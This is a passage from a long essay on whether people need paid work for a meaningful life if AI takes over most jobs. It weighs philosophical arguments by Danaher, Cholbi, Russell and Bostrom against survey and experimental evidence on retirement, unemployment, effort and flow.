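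But most adult amateurs have a job, a family or both, so chess doesn't have to make their lives meaningful on its own. Researchers would learn more by asking people who retired early and now spend thirty hours a week on bridge or fell running whether their lives feel purposeful, and comparing their answers with those of retired volunteers.

### Whether trivial pursuits are enough

The most common objection to Danaher is that a life of games is a lesser life because the player contributes nothing. He replies that every way of life gives up some good things for others, and that scientists and campaigners often neglect their friends and families. He also suspects that critics think success in a game is unreal, when the skill behind it is as real as any other. Neither reply fully answers the objection. A critic can agree that a chess master's skill is real and still think it's a pity that she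 has nothing more important to use it on.

His other reply is that people may have a duty to withdraw. If self-driving cars turn out to be much safer, nobody should insist on driving among other people for pleasure, and the same might apply to medicine or research. This is a good reason to let machines do the important things, but it doesn't show that the activities left to people are enough for a meaningful life.

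Another objection to Danaher is that status would take the place of money. Online chess suggests it might, since people use software to cheat in free games where the only prize is a higher rating. Chess.com closes many thousands of accounts for this every month. In Suits's terms, a cheat wants the goal without accepting the rules. Danaher replies that removing one distorting pressure is still worthwhile if another remains, and most players do not cheat.

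Michael Hauskeller, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, thinks people would need much less than Danaher supposes. His Daily Philosophy article *Should We Fear Technological Unemployment?* responds to the earlier proposal that people should integrate with machines, but his argument applies to games too. He says unemployment hurts because people lose income and respect and have never learned to use free time. If everyone stopped working at the same time, with enough to live on, only the problem of free time would remain, and people could adjust to it gradually, as they do to retirement. They would not have to do anything impressive, because people already find meaning in books they didn't write and landscapes they didn't design, and could also find it in what machines achieve.

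The first half of this agrees with much of the evidence on unemployed and retired people. Hauskeller supports the second half by saying that the idle rich seem no more likely than others to live meaningless lives, but he offers no measurements. Ostrander's wealthy women also sat on the opera's board as well as enjoying its performances. The Navier–Stokes result gave mathematicians something wonderful to contemplate too, but many of them had hoped to make such discoveries themselves and were miserable.

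### What a machine can't do for you

In their paper *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm named a related problem in the workplace. An achievement gap occurs when a machine does something good and no person deserves the credit. It is the counterpart of the responsibility gap, which philosophers already worried about, where a machine does harm and no person is clearly to blame. A doctor who passes on a program's correct diagnosis has helped her patient, but she has little reason to be proud of it. As programs improve, more jobs could give people as little reason for pride.

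Games can avoid this gap because players are free to ban computer help. A doctor can't refuse that help without failing her patient, but a chess player harms nobody by refusing it. If a player uses it secretly, the win isn't hers and everyone agrees that she cheated.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligent AI, takes the thought further in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He distinguishes shallow redundancy, where machines do all the paid work, from deep redundancy, where people's efforts in the rest of life become pointless too. In the first case, a woman without a job could still go to the gym, choose her own furniture and bring up her children. In the second, a pill would keep her as fit as exercise would, a program would know better than she does which sofa she would like, and a robot might be the better parent. This is a thought experiment about what would be left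 if technology could do everything that physics allows.

One of his answers is artificial purpose. A person can adopt a goal that includes doing the thing herself, by certain means. If she wants to reach a summit on foot, no machine can do that for her, since a helicopter would only put her on the same spot. Even a drug that made her a perfect climber overnight wouldn't end the game, because climbers could refuse it, just as athletes already ban performance-enhancing drugs. Games are therefore among the last purposes that machines could make redundant. But the climber has to keep wanting something she knows she could have more easily, which the people in Suits's Utopia could not do.

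Taking pride in an accomplishment that isn't useful may be easier when other people are involved. Bostrom thinks some purposes would survive because other people want a particular person to do something, or because a tradition calls for it. A village football team, for example, needs eleven people. A robot could keep goal better than the goalkeeper, but the rules don't allow robots, and if he doesn't turn up he lets down ten friends. Noonan says that people need to be needed, and the goalkeeper is needed even though saving a penalty benefits nobody outside the two teams.

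## The argument that wanting to work is a rationalisation

Russell argued in *In Praise of Idleness* (1932) that the belief in the dignity of labour was first spread by people who lived off the work of others. Before the Industrial Revolution, a family could produce little more than it needed to stay alive, and warriors and priests took the surplus. At first they took it by force, but they needed less force once they had persuaded many peasants that hard work was a duty. Russell blamed landowners in particular, whose idleness depended on other people's work. He remembered an old duchess complaining about new public holidays: "What do the poor want with holidays? They ought to work."

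Russell thought machines had made this ethic useless as well as unfair. In his example, an invention lets the men who make the world's pins produce twice as many in a day. They could all work four hours instead of eight, but they keep working eight, some employers go bankrupt, and half the men lose their jobs. The total leisure is the same as if everyone had worked four hours, but half the men have all of it and no wages. Russell wanted a four-hour day rather than no work at all, and he accepted that anyone who lives on what others produce owes something in return.

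Russell's history is a sketch, and it better explains why people feel they ought to work than why they find meaning in it. He doubted that workers found such meaning. He had never heard a working man call manual labour the best part of his life, and he thought workers got what happiness they had from their leisure. Yet when American writers interviewed older people a few years later, many were proud of a hard job done well. Russell's argument applies to them only if preaching about the duty to work changed what they cared about as well as what they felt obliged to do.

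### Cholbi and the fox

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues in *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference* (2018) that people want to work largely because unjust conditions have closed off the alternatives, and that governments should therefore give this desire less weight than others.

It is reasonable to stop wanting something that is no longer available, such as a favourite coffee shop that has closed. To show how this kind of adjustment can go wrong, Cholbi uses an example from Jon Elster, the philosopher who did most to introduce the idea of adaptive preferences. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes declares that he never liked grapes. He is right to walk away, but he has no evidence about how the grapes taste. Cholbi thinks people make this mistake to protect their opinion of themselves, because not getting something worthless isn't a failure.

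Most people with adaptive preferences have never tried to get what they say they don't want. In a society that keeps women out of universities, many women may say they don't want a degree. They know that men get degrees, but have grown up thinking of university as a place for other people. Cholbi calls an option like this unthinkable. If a government took the women at their word, it would have no reason to let them in.

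Cholbi gives several reasons for thinking that people learned to want work under unjust conditions. Three-fifths of people in poverty in Britain live in a household where somebody has a job. Commuting takes the average American worker about 180 hours a year and costs about $2,600. Employers test workers for drugs, watch what they do on their computers, tell them what to wear and sometimes punish them for their politics, and few people would put up with this from an elected government. Nearly everyone needs a job to live decently, so jobs are hard to refuse. He accepts that many well-paid, skilled or unionised workers get a fair deal.

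He also thinks that most people can no longer imagine a life without work. Governments make benefits depend on looking for a job, and politicians of the left and right promise more jobs. Couples "work on" their marriages, and parents call raising children a job. As an example of this way of thinking, Lewis's sympathetic reply, *Beyond the work-centred society* (2018), cites the Labour politician Chuka Umunna's remark that losing work robs people of their purpose in life.

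People can want something under unjust conditions without wanting it because of them. A prisoner might love chess for the same reasons as anyone else. Cholbi therefore needs evidence that injustice produced the desire to work, and he points to a mismatch between how people judge their work as a whole and how they judge its parts. In a RAND survey of over 3,000 American workers, more than half reported unpleasant or possibly hazardous conditions and nearly one in five reported a hostile or threatening workplace, yet four out of five found their work meaningful in some way. Cholbi argues that if people dislike most of what work consists of and still can't imagine life without it, social conditioning has probably distorted their judgement. Without this mismatch, he would have shown that people want jobs and that many jobs are bad, but not that the two are connected.

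### What American workers said in 2008

His other main evidence for the mismatch is *The Anxious American Worker* (Jenkins, Kopicki and colleagues, 2008), a survey of 1,000 Americans in May 2008, as the country was entering a recession. Respondents with jobs said how satisfied they were with the job as a whole and with six aspects of it.

| | Very satisfied (%) | Very or somewhat satisfied (%) |
|---|---|---|
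| Job as a whole | 53 | 91 |
| Hours | 46 | 83 |
| Education and training | 40 | 67 |
| Health cover | 35 | 62 |
| Pension | 31 | 62 |
| Expected retirement age | 29 | 61 |
| Income | 28 | 74 |

Cholbi points out that about half were satisfied with their jobs as a whole, but fewer than half were very satisfied with any one of the six aspects. The half he describes as satisfied with their jobs were in fact *very* satisfied, and nine in ten were satisfied with their jobs to some degree. Most people were also at least somewhat satisfied with each of the six aspects. This doesn't look much like finding "nearly every aspect" of work undesirable, as he puts it.

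The six aspects that Jenkins and colleagues list are all terms of employment, and they do not include co-workers, skill or usefulness. A hospice nurse who loves looking after her patients but has poor pay and a worse pension would give exactly the answers that Cholbi finds irrational, and she would have good reasons for them. Jenkins and colleagues borrow the writer David Kusnet's phrase that Americans may love their work but hate their jobs.

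The same workers seem to have thought clearly about how much they wanted to work. Among salaried workers, 42 percent wanted fewer hours and 4 percent wanted more. Among hourly workers, who earn more by working longer, 22 percent wanted fewer and 26 percent wanted more. People who were dogmatic about work would presumably care less about whether the extra hours were paid.

The RAND figures support Cholbi's argument better because they describe the working day itself. But many worthwhile things are unpleasant in most of their details. Parents of a newborn would rate their sleep, finances, noise and hours poorly, yet we don't conclude that injustice has conditioned them to love the baby. People can value something whose details they dislike because of conditioning or devotion, and these surveys don't show which.

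People also seem able to imagine life without a job, but they can't afford to stop working. Three-quarters of the workers in Jacobs's survey said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary or less, and most people look forward to retiring at some point. Cholbi's description fits someone who wouldn't give up their job for any income, but even that person may simply like the work.

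### Sour grapes on the other side

The love of work could be well founded even if Cholbi is right about where it came from. A girl whose parents made her practise the violin to impress the neighbours may love playing at forty for reasons that have nothing to do with the neighbours. Cholbi mostly avoids the mistake of judging a value by its origin. He claims that people who prefer work lack good evidence for their preference because they have never tried anything else, which leaves open whether they are right.

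The sensible response is to let people try the alternatives to work. Cholbi recommends shorter working weeks, earlier retirement, benefits that don't depend on looking for a job, and more tolerance of young people who take their time before starting one. Someone who disagrees with him about work could support all of this, because it would show who was right. His advice that governments should meanwhile discount people's desire for a job is harder to accept, because unemployed people suffer from not having a job they want, whether or not they have good reasons for wanting it. He knows this, and he wants the change to be gradual so that they have time to adjust.

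The fable also fits some people without jobs better than it fits workers. The fox wanted something, couldn't get it and decided it was worthless. If the Marienthal father who wrote 130 job applications had then decided that only fools have jobs, he would have been like the fox. Some mothers who couldn't find childcare and now say they prefer to be at home may be doing the same. If machines took most of the jobs, people who then said they had never wanted one would be in the fox's position too.

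Cholbi could reply that a preference is suspect only if people form it under unjust conditions, and that a society which shared out what its machines produced would be fair, so its citizens' contentment would not be suspect. But then nobody could tell whether contentment is genuine just by asking people how they feel, because they would first have to decide whether the society is just. If a few owners controlled the machines and kept everyone else quiet with an allowance, the contentment of the rest would be as doubtful as that of Russell's dutiful peasants.

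### Danaher's objection to jobs

Danaher thinks we can criticise work without telling happy workers that they are deluded. He sees some merit in the idea that they have absorbed an ideology, but he finds it hard to believe that everyone who says she loves her job is mistaken. He objects to the system of paid employment, which he thinks is bad for most workers even though some do very well out of it.

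Danaher compares work to other situations in which each person acts sensibly and everyone ends up worse off. For example, a clerk might answer emails at night to get ahead of her colleagues. They start doing the same to keep up, and soon they all work in the evenings and none of them is ahead. Danaher lists other faults, including bosses' arbitrary power over staff, insecure contracts and growing inequality. He expects technology to make most of them worse, since it helps employers watch workers and reach them at home.

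These are reasons to reform jobs, but not necessarily to abolish them. Danaher acknowledges this, so he also needs to show that life without a job could be better. Russell argued that people with more leisure would paint, write and do science, as the old leisure class did. Danaher finds this rather aristocratic, and too close to the work ethic, because it still judges a life by what it produces. He prefers to say that people could do what they most want to do.

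He adds the philosopher Brian O'Connor's defence of doing very little. Immanuel Kant held that people have a duty not to waste their talents, and many later philosophers have thought that a free person needs goals. O'Connor replies that someone who has to satisfy an employer and a market is living partly by other people's choices, and that fear of losing money or status makes her easy to manipulate. An idle person with a secure income is much harder to manipulate. This is a good argument about freedom but a weaker one about meaning, since a person can freely choose a life that she later finds empty.

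Danaher takes happy workers at their word, so he can't dismiss what they say in the easiest way, by calling it a rationalisation. If a woman's job really makes her life feel worthwhile, knowing the faults of the labour market won't make up for losing it. So his argument only works if she can find something as good elsewhere, and whether she can depends largely on what people find meaningful about work.

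### Effort

People might value something just because it was hard to get, an effect psychologists call effort justification. In an experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, women had to go through an initiation before they could join a discussion group. Some had to read very embarrassing sexual material aloud, and others read something milder. All of them then heard a discussion about sexual behaviour in animals. *The Effect of Perceived Effort on Reward Valuation*, a later study of the brain's response to rewards, describes how the women who had gone through the more embarrassing initiation thought better of the group. The usual explanation is that people find it uncomfortable to believe they suffered for nothing, so they decide the reward was worth it.

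If this happens after an embarrassing half-hour, it could easily happen after thirty years in an office. A clerk who tells herself that the filing mattered would be rationalising in the strict sense, because the reason she gives for valuing her job would not be why she values it.

The effect isn't equally reliable everywhere. In *Sour grapes and sweet victories*, people exerted physical force to obtain various items, and the researchers found no consistent sign that people valued an item more when they had exerted more force. The researchers warn against reading too much into this because they, not the participants, had chosen the level of force. A preference for hard-won rewards also doesn't have to be an excuse. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, a review of research on pigeons, includes it among the human biases that pigeons share. Pigeons probably aren't protecting their self-respect, and the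 food may just seem better to them after an effort.

More recent research measures meaning directly, including *Experimental Evidence That Exerting Effort Increases Meaning* (2025), by the psychologists Aidan Campbell, Yiyi Wang and Michael Inzlicht. Campbell told the Rotman School of Management that people who have to work harder at a task find it more meaningful, whatever their temperament, but that they don't seem to like tasks they are bound to fail.

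Temperament matters for how much meaning people get from effort in general. For *Meaningfulness of Effort*, Campbell, Inzlicht and Joanne Chung surveyed 3,323 people, including students and military veterans. Those who tended to find effort meaningful also reported more meaning in life, more job satisfaction and less distress. Some of them may find effort meaningful because their lives are going well, rather than the other way round.

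It is still unclear why effort has this effect. Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders, in *Effort paradox redux*, suggest that effort justification may be part of the explanation, along with what people learn from their culture and from past rewards. People may also credit the effort with the pleasure they got from the outcome, in which case effort would have no value of its own. Hurka's account of difficulty suggests another explanation. If carrying out a complicated plan is good in itself, people who find hard tasks meaningful may simply be recognising that value.

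Clay, Mlynski and colleagues, in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, showed that people can learn to like effort. Participants who had been rewarded for trying hard at a mental task later chose harder tasks, even though they knew they would get no reward for them. This gives Russell's account a mechanism that doesn't depend on preaching. If a society pays people for their effort from the age of sixteen, many of them may come to want effort for its own sake. Their enjoyment would be real rather than a rationalisation, but they would have acquired it through having to earn a living.

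However, effort doesn't require a job. Running a marathon, learning the oboe and nursing a sick child are all hard. If people mainly need to do something difficult, a job is only one way to meet that need.

People don't judge a task by effort alone. They usually want more money for a dull, repetitive task if it is pointless than if it has even a small purpose. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, found that it also matters whom people think they are working with. Participants in their experiment dealt with the same advertising slogans, but some believed that AI had written them. Brookings reports that this group rated the task as 0.07 standard deviations less meaningful, a very small difference. About a quarter of participants volunteered a slogan of their own, and those who believed AI had written the others were 3.4 percentage points less likely to do so. Effort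 justification can't explain this, because both groups had put in the same effort up to then.

### How people feel while they are working

If people talk themselves into valuing work, they should feel worse while doing it than they claim when they look back. Bryson and MacKerron (2016), in *Are you happy while you work?*, used a smartphone app that prompted people in Britain at random moments to record how they felt and what they were doing. An earlier version of the study had more than a million reports from tens of thousands of people. The study compared each person's reports with one another, so the results don't merely reflect a difference between cheerful and gloomy people.

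People were less happy during paid work than during any of the other 39 activities they could report, except being ill in bed. According to PsyPost, work lowered happiness by 7 to 8 percent and lowered relaxation slightly more. Yet Bryson and MacKerron note that in ordinary surveys, where people judge their lives as a whole, having a job adds a lot to their satisfaction.

We would expect this gap if wanting to work were a rationalisation, but there are other ways to explain it. Wages improve the rest of life, so people have reason to count them when they rate their lives as a whole. People usually go for a walk or see friends when they feel like it, but they have to go to work even when they are tired or have quarrelled with a spouse. How somebody feels at a given moment is also a poor guide to meaning. A mountaineer who is cold and frightened for much of a climb can later count it among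 the best things she has done without deceiving herself.

Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, the psychologist who introduced the idea of flow, or complete absorption in a task, had a more favourable view of working hours. Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989), in *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, collected reports from 78 workers at random moments over a week, and counted them as being in flow when a task was challenging and they had the skill for it. The great majority of these moments came at work. People in flow had better experiences in most respects, whether at work or at leisure. Yet the workers were more motivated in their leisure time. Rob Henderson's essay *The Paradox of Work* gives figures from Csikszentmihalyi's later book, in which people spent about three-quarters of their time at work actually working and reported flow in 54 percent of that.

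The two results are compatible, since someone concentrating on a difficult repair can be absorbed without feeling especially happy. The definition of flow also favours work over rest, because it requires a challenge. But flow occurs outside jobs too. Moneta recounts in *Applications of Flow to Work* that Csikszentmihalyi first described it in the early 1970s after interviewing rock climbers, dancers and chess players, as well as surgeons.

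Most people don't spend their free time on demanding hobbies such as climbing, however. Henderson notes that the typical American adult gained about six hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 1995 and spent most of it on television. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a study of 15,000 Americans in which television and films took up about 70 percent of leisure time. The psychologist Laurie Santos told the newspaper that effortful activities, especially with other people, often make us happier than being idle, but that people tend to choose the easier option. Henderson concludes that most people need to work.

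In 1932 Russell admitted that a man who has worked long hours all his life will be bored if he suddenly stops, and that people have to learn to use leisure well. But he thought people preferred cinemas and the radio to dancing because work had tired them out, and he expected them to become more active if they had more free time. The unemployed men of Marienthal did not become more active, but they were also poor. Attitudes may matter as well as tiredness, since people who think leisure is a waste of time tend to enjoy it less. Workers who have learned to feel guilty about resting are therefore not a fair test of what free time could be.

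### When people no longer have to work

If people value work only because they have to do it, they should value it less once they no longer have to. The change might take a while, because habits and other people's opinions persist after the need for money ends. Evidence from retirement fits this prediction. People who left their jobs on reaching a pension age felt more purposeful, and the long-term unemployed became more satisfied as soon as they could call themselves retired. The nobles at Versailles fit it too, since they had never needed jobs and don't seem to have missed them. Lottery winners fit it less well, because most of them kept working. Most of the Rohingya refugees were willing to go on counting their neighbours for no pay, which is the hardest finding to reconcile with the prediction.

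Cholbi cites lottery winners as evidence that the desire to work runs deep. A bus driver who keeps his job after winning $20 million may still be conditioned by forty years of work. But no lottery winner could count against the theory that wanting to work is a rationalisation if its defenders take quitting as evidence that people work only from necessity and staying as evidence of conditioning. To make the theory testable, they have to specify how long the conditioning lasts or who has escaped it.

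Even so, the refugees' wish to work is hard to dismiss as rationalisation. Many had asked for something to do before anyone offered them a job, so they can't have been justifying effort they had already made. Rationalisation might explain why workers said they felt better, but it doesn't easily explain why they also did better on memory and arithmetic tests. They may have learned in Myanmar to want work, as Clay and colleagues' participants learned to want harder tasks, but by then working was doing them some good.

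It is more plausible that people are right to value much of what they get from work, such as difficulty, respect and being useful, but wrong to assume that only an employer can provide it. Cholbi's idea of the unthinkable fits this mistake better than it fits the love of work. Someone who has worked full-time since leaving school and spends her evenings recovering has seldom had the energy to find out whether anything else would provide these things equally well.

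## What would change if AI did most paid work

AI could give many people time to find out what they value besides work, including people who never asked for that time. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. But mass unemployment has not happened, and the evidence so far on how AI affects jobs is mixed.

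In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming, employment among people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 16 percent relative to the least exposed occupations, according to The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* But across all ages, job growth has sped up by about a percentage point more in highly exposed industries than in others. If both results are right, AI may be making some professions harder for young people to enter without eliminating them.

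People have expected machines to end the need for work before. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off and might work fifteen hours a week. He feared that mankind would then be "deprived of its traditional purpose" (quoted by O'Neill and colleagues). He saw an early sign of this in the nervous breakdowns of rich men's wives, who had servants to do the housework. He also thought most people would need a little work to be content for ages to come, but he blamed this on habits bred over many generations and didn't think it was permanent.

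Keynes was about right about how much incomes would rise, but he expected working hours to fall much further than they have. Americans with private-sector jobs still average about 34 hours a week. One explanation is that people have used their higher productivity to buy more instead of working less. According to Econlib, an economics website, AI won't change this, because people will keep finding new things to want. But new wants create jobs only if people can satisfy them better or more cheaply than machines.

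### What people expect

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned since 2025 that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within about five years. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* reports that he repeated this on Fox News, naming finance, consulting, law and technology. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most tasks in such jobs within 12 to 18 months. Elon Musk told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that a point would come "where no job is needed", and asked how people would find meaning if a "magic genie" could do everything for them (quoted in Scripter, 2026, *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*).

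These men sell AI, and a warning that it will replace lawyers also advertises what it can do, but they also see new systems before the public does. Amodei has described a milder outcome too, saying in May 2026 that if AI did 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a lawyer who no longer spends hours on routine documents and has more time to understand what her client wants. She would probably find her job more meaningful, at least until AI could do the last 10 percent too.

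Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans about a world where robots and AI did almost all paid work, and 67 percent agreed that people need jobs for purpose and dignity. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that even among young people and non-voters, fewer than 30 percent saw the chance to pursue their own interests as a good thing. Overall, people preferred a government job guarantee to a basic income, and the most popular form of ownership for the AI systems was an equal share for every citizen.

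ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticises a later Blue Rose report as campaign material, because its last slide shows that it aimed to find which messages about AI win votes for Democrats. That doesn't make the 67 percent figure wrong, but the statement people agreed with is hard to interpret. Someone could agree that jobs give people "purpose and dignity" because they think unemployment is humiliating, without thinking it makes life meaningless. The statement was also about people in general. Most of the workers Jacobs surveyed would have left their own jobs in exchange for a full salary, so some of the 67 percent may believe, like Russell's duchess, that other people need to work.

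In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked nearly 1,000 American voters what people should do for income and purpose if AI keeps taking over work. *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* reports that many suggested other work, such as caring for people or skilled trades, and some questioned whether income should depend on a job at all.

### Losing meaning before losing the job

All these predictions assume that people keep whatever meaning their work gives them until they lose their jobs. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, argues that they may lose some of it sooner. In his economic model, workers value not only pay but also producing something useful and knowing that their own performance makes a difference. Once a machine can do the task, the product is just as useful, but the worker makes less difference to whether anyone gets it, even if her employer never buys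 the machine.

Suppose a translator would want $50 an hour for a job she found pointless, but accepts $40 to translate letters for hospital patients because they depend on her. A machine that translates equally well costs $45 an hour to run, so the hospital keeps her. Then the developer demonstrates the machine in public, and the translator learns that the patients would manage without her. She now wants $48, so the hospital switches to the machine, although it is no better or cheaper than before.

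The developer can profit by charging, say, $47. But the same letters now use $45 of computing, when $40 was once enough to make the translator willing to do them. Together, the developer, the hospital and the translator are worse off. The developer has profited from destroying something that mattered to the translator. In an earlier version of the paper, Gans called this a "meaning externality", a harm to people outside the sale. If the translator can't renegotiate her pay, she may put up with a duller job. Gans also separated a machine's quality from its publicity there. A better machine produces better translations, whereas more publicity for the same machine only makes the translator feel less needed.

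Being replaceable by AI may matter more than being replaceable by a colleague. Nurses have always known that a colleague could take their shift, but that colleague would have less time for her own patients, so every nurse still makes a difference. A program that can serve every hospital at once could take over a nurse's patients without taking time from any others, so her work might no longer make that difference.

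Gans has shown that this could happen, but not how often it does. SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) describes the evidence he relies on, a study of twenty European countries in which the growth in industrial robots between 2005 and 2020 was associated with a 3.5 percent fall in how meaningful the average worker found the job. Those robots were already in use, so the study can't isolate the effect of a demonstration. The slogan experiment by Nikolova and colleagues comes closer to isolating it, but people who believed AI had written the slogans found the task only slightly less meaningful. The young mathematicians fit the model better because most of them lost motivation while they still had their posts, though many were also worried about their careers.

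If people valued work only to make the best of having to do it, a demonstration that AI can do their job shouldn't change much. The translator needs her wage as much as before, so she has just as much reason to tell herself that her job matters. If she finds it less meaningful anyway, she must have cared about what she contributed. But SmarterArticles notes that Gans counts any loss of felt meaning as a harm, even when the worker had overestimated her importance and the demonstration corrected this. On Wolf's account, that worker's life is no less meaningful than it was, because she has lost only an illusion.

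Automation used to affect mainly repetitive jobs that people didn't much enjoy. Using newer estimates of which jobs AI can do, O'Neill and colleagues find that automation now also reaches jobs that people find satisfying and meaningful. Workers would most like AI to take over the tasks they consider pointless, according to *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026). In Gans's model, however, developers have an additional incentive to automate meaningful tasks, because automating those tasks raises the price of the human alternative most.

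### Three factors

According to Chan and colleagues, how well people cope with losing their jobs will depend on whether they have a choice about working, whether other activities supply what their job did, and the society around them, including its norms and benefits system. Retirees do much better than unemployed people because the two groups differ on all three. The researchers conclude that a basic income would help but fall well short, because money alone doesn't restore standing, structure or control over one's life.

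They may be right, but they left out the trials of basic income because most recipients went on working. They therefore inferred their conclusion from other groups, such as the unemployed, most of whom had too little money as well as no job. The evidence for their second factor is also weaker than they suggest, since the trials of volunteering mostly failed to show that it gives people more purpose. In their striking example of what government jobs can do, young men who joined the Civilian Conservation Corps, an American work programme of the 1930s, lived about a year longer and earned 4.6 percent more over their lives. But the men also grew taller, so regular meals may explain part of the benefit.

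Chan and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the studies come from societies organised around jobs. They did not cover people who retire in their thirties or poor countries where many people have long been without regular work. They also chose the studies by judgement, without a fixed protocol, and they work for a company that develops AI. Most of the evidence is about satisfaction and health, and little is about purpose.

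AI might take some people's jobs while others keep theirs, or it might leave almost nobody with a job. These two outcomes would test every version of the claim that a meaningful life needs work except the conceptual one, which no survey can test. The table shows what each view implies if everyone has enough to live on.

| | Some people lose their jobs | Almost nobody has a job |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological claim | Jobless people lose their sense of purpose | Most people lose it, and their children do not regain it |
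| Conditional claim | Jobless people lose it, especially where the norm to work is strong | People regain it as the norm fades |
| One-source claim | Jobless people with other sources of meaning keep it | Most people keep it if they have other sources |
| Rationalisation view | People go on wanting jobs while most of their neighbours have them | People gradually stop wanting jobs |

### If some people lose their jobs and others don't

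Chan and colleagues expect that if AI did most paid work, the norm that people should work would persist, and most people who lost a job would suffer much as unemployed people do now. They might suffer for longer, because an economic recovery would not bring back an occupation that had disappeared. Money would help a lot. After factory and office closures, depression rose almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have better benefits. Savings protected the Americans but made no difference for the Europeans, who presumably needed them less.

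People who keep their jobs would be affected too. In several studies, employed people felt worse when more people around them were unemployed. They may feel guilty, fear they will be next, or stay in a job they dislike because they doubt they could find another. Widespread unemployment could be less shameful, as Clark's British results suggest, but not necessarily less harmful. The Danish workers whose workplaces closed were more likely to die where local unemployment was high.

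The psychological and conditional claims both imply that jobless people would suffer in this future, so their suffering could not show which claim is right. Comparing places would be more informative. Pinto and Graham (2021) studied men of prime working age who neither had a job nor were looking for one. In the United States these men were the unhappiest, most stressed and angriest group, but in Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa they were much more content relative to other people. Pinto and Graham suggest that being without a job carries less stigma in those regions because unstable, informal work has long been common there. This fits the conditional claim, though the study did not measure stigma directly in that comparison, and men in those regions may also rely more on their families.

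Philosophers such as Danaher point out that work is only one source of meaning, and that people who lose their jobs can find it in sport, family, learning or civic life. Scripter replies that this is true in general but may not help a particular person. A court interpreter who loses her job at 52 has built her skills, her reputation and most of her friendships around interpreting. If she takes up pottery, she starts without the thirty years of experience she had in her old job. Lee Sedol is in much the same position. He has a Go school and a television series, but still no "main" thing.

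Scripter is right about this loss, but people also lose things that can't be replaced when they are widowed or emigrate, and many still build meaningful lives. His argument is also about people whose lives took shape around a job, so it doesn't apply to their children. Tae Wan Kim and Alan Scheller-Wolf, whom he cites, make the sharper point that talk of other sources of meaning can be a rationalisation that lets others dismiss what the unemployed have lost. A government might, for example, close its job centres and advise people to take up a hobby.

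A future in which AI did most paid work would tell us little about whether wanting to work is a rationalisation. Cholbi thinks people want jobs because they live in a society where nearly everyone needs one, and most people would still need one in this future. He would therefore expect the unemployed to go on wanting jobs, as would someone who thinks the desire is well founded. People who had lost a job but received their full wage for life would be a better test. If they still badly wanted a job after ten years, Cholbi could explain it only by the influence of neighbours who still needed one.

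### If almost nobody has a job

If nearly everyone were without a job, few people would feel inferior to employed neighbours. Chan and colleagues think expectations about work could then change radically, though not at once. If the conditional claim is right, people's sense of purpose might fall while the norm lasted, then recover. If the psychological claim is right, it would not recover, even among people who grew up after the jobs had gone.

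If AI did almost all paid work, people would lose their jobs without choosing to, but nobody would expect them to have one. This would also help separate the effects of choice from those of social expectations, which usually go together. If choice matters most, these people should do badly. Evidence from Germany suggests otherwise, because long-term unemployed people there became more satisfied when they retired, even when the rules required it. But they had already lost their jobs, so they gave up much less than someone still working would.

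Researchers would find the results hard to interpret. With almost no workers left for comparison, they would have to rely on questionnaires from before the change, and people's standards might have fallen since, as Lazarsfeld thought they had in Marienthal. People's behaviour would be better evidence. If the love of work is a rationalisation, it should fade once nobody needs a wage, and it should be weaker among 25-year-olds who never expected to have a job than among their parents. If those 25-year-olds still went looking for fixed hours, a boss and a useful task, as many Rohingya refugees did, that would be strong evidence against the rationalisation view. If they dismissed the idea, that would be strong evidence against the claim that people have a psychological need for work.

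Keynes expected some work to remain and people to share it as evenly as they could. Social norms might also change, so that people looked down on anyone who did nothing for others, paid or unpaid. Parents would still bring up children and neighbours would still help one another, so we would learn only whether people need paid work. Danaher fears that machines might take over much of the unpaid work too, and Collier expects people to fall back on family and connections for respect. Either change could weaken people's sense of purpose for reasons that had little to do with jobs.

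### Citizens of the Gulf states

The nearest existing case is probably the oil-rich Gulf states, where citizens depend far less than most people on doing work that others need. In the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up more than 85 percent of the population, and citizens make up only 8 to 10 percent of the workforce. According to Migration Information Source, an online journal, rulers secured citizens' allegiance partly through well-paid government jobs, services and subsidies, and excluded migrants from these benefits. GPA's *Public-private employment divide persists* reports that 80.1 percent of Kuwaiti citizens with jobs still worked for the state in June 2026.

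Governments that could afford to pay people for doing nothing mostly gave them jobs instead. According to an LSE analysis (2014), most citizens play no part in the productive side of their economies, and overstaffing makes the civil service inefficient. Yet Chan and colleagues cite research in which public employees in Arab countries were happier and more satisfied with their lives than private-sector employees. Many young Gulf citizens would rather stay unemployed and wait for a government post than take a private job.

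Better pay, security and lighter workloads could explain this, so it doesn't show that the jobs give people a sense of purpose. A job can provide status and a timetable without being useful. If such jobs did make people feel that their lives had a point, the feeling would be a little like the "illusion of being useful" that one of Ostrander's wealthy women described. People who want a job guarantee after AI should therefore care about what the jobs are for. Gramatneusiedl's carpentry and childcare would be more clearly useful than redundant clerical work.

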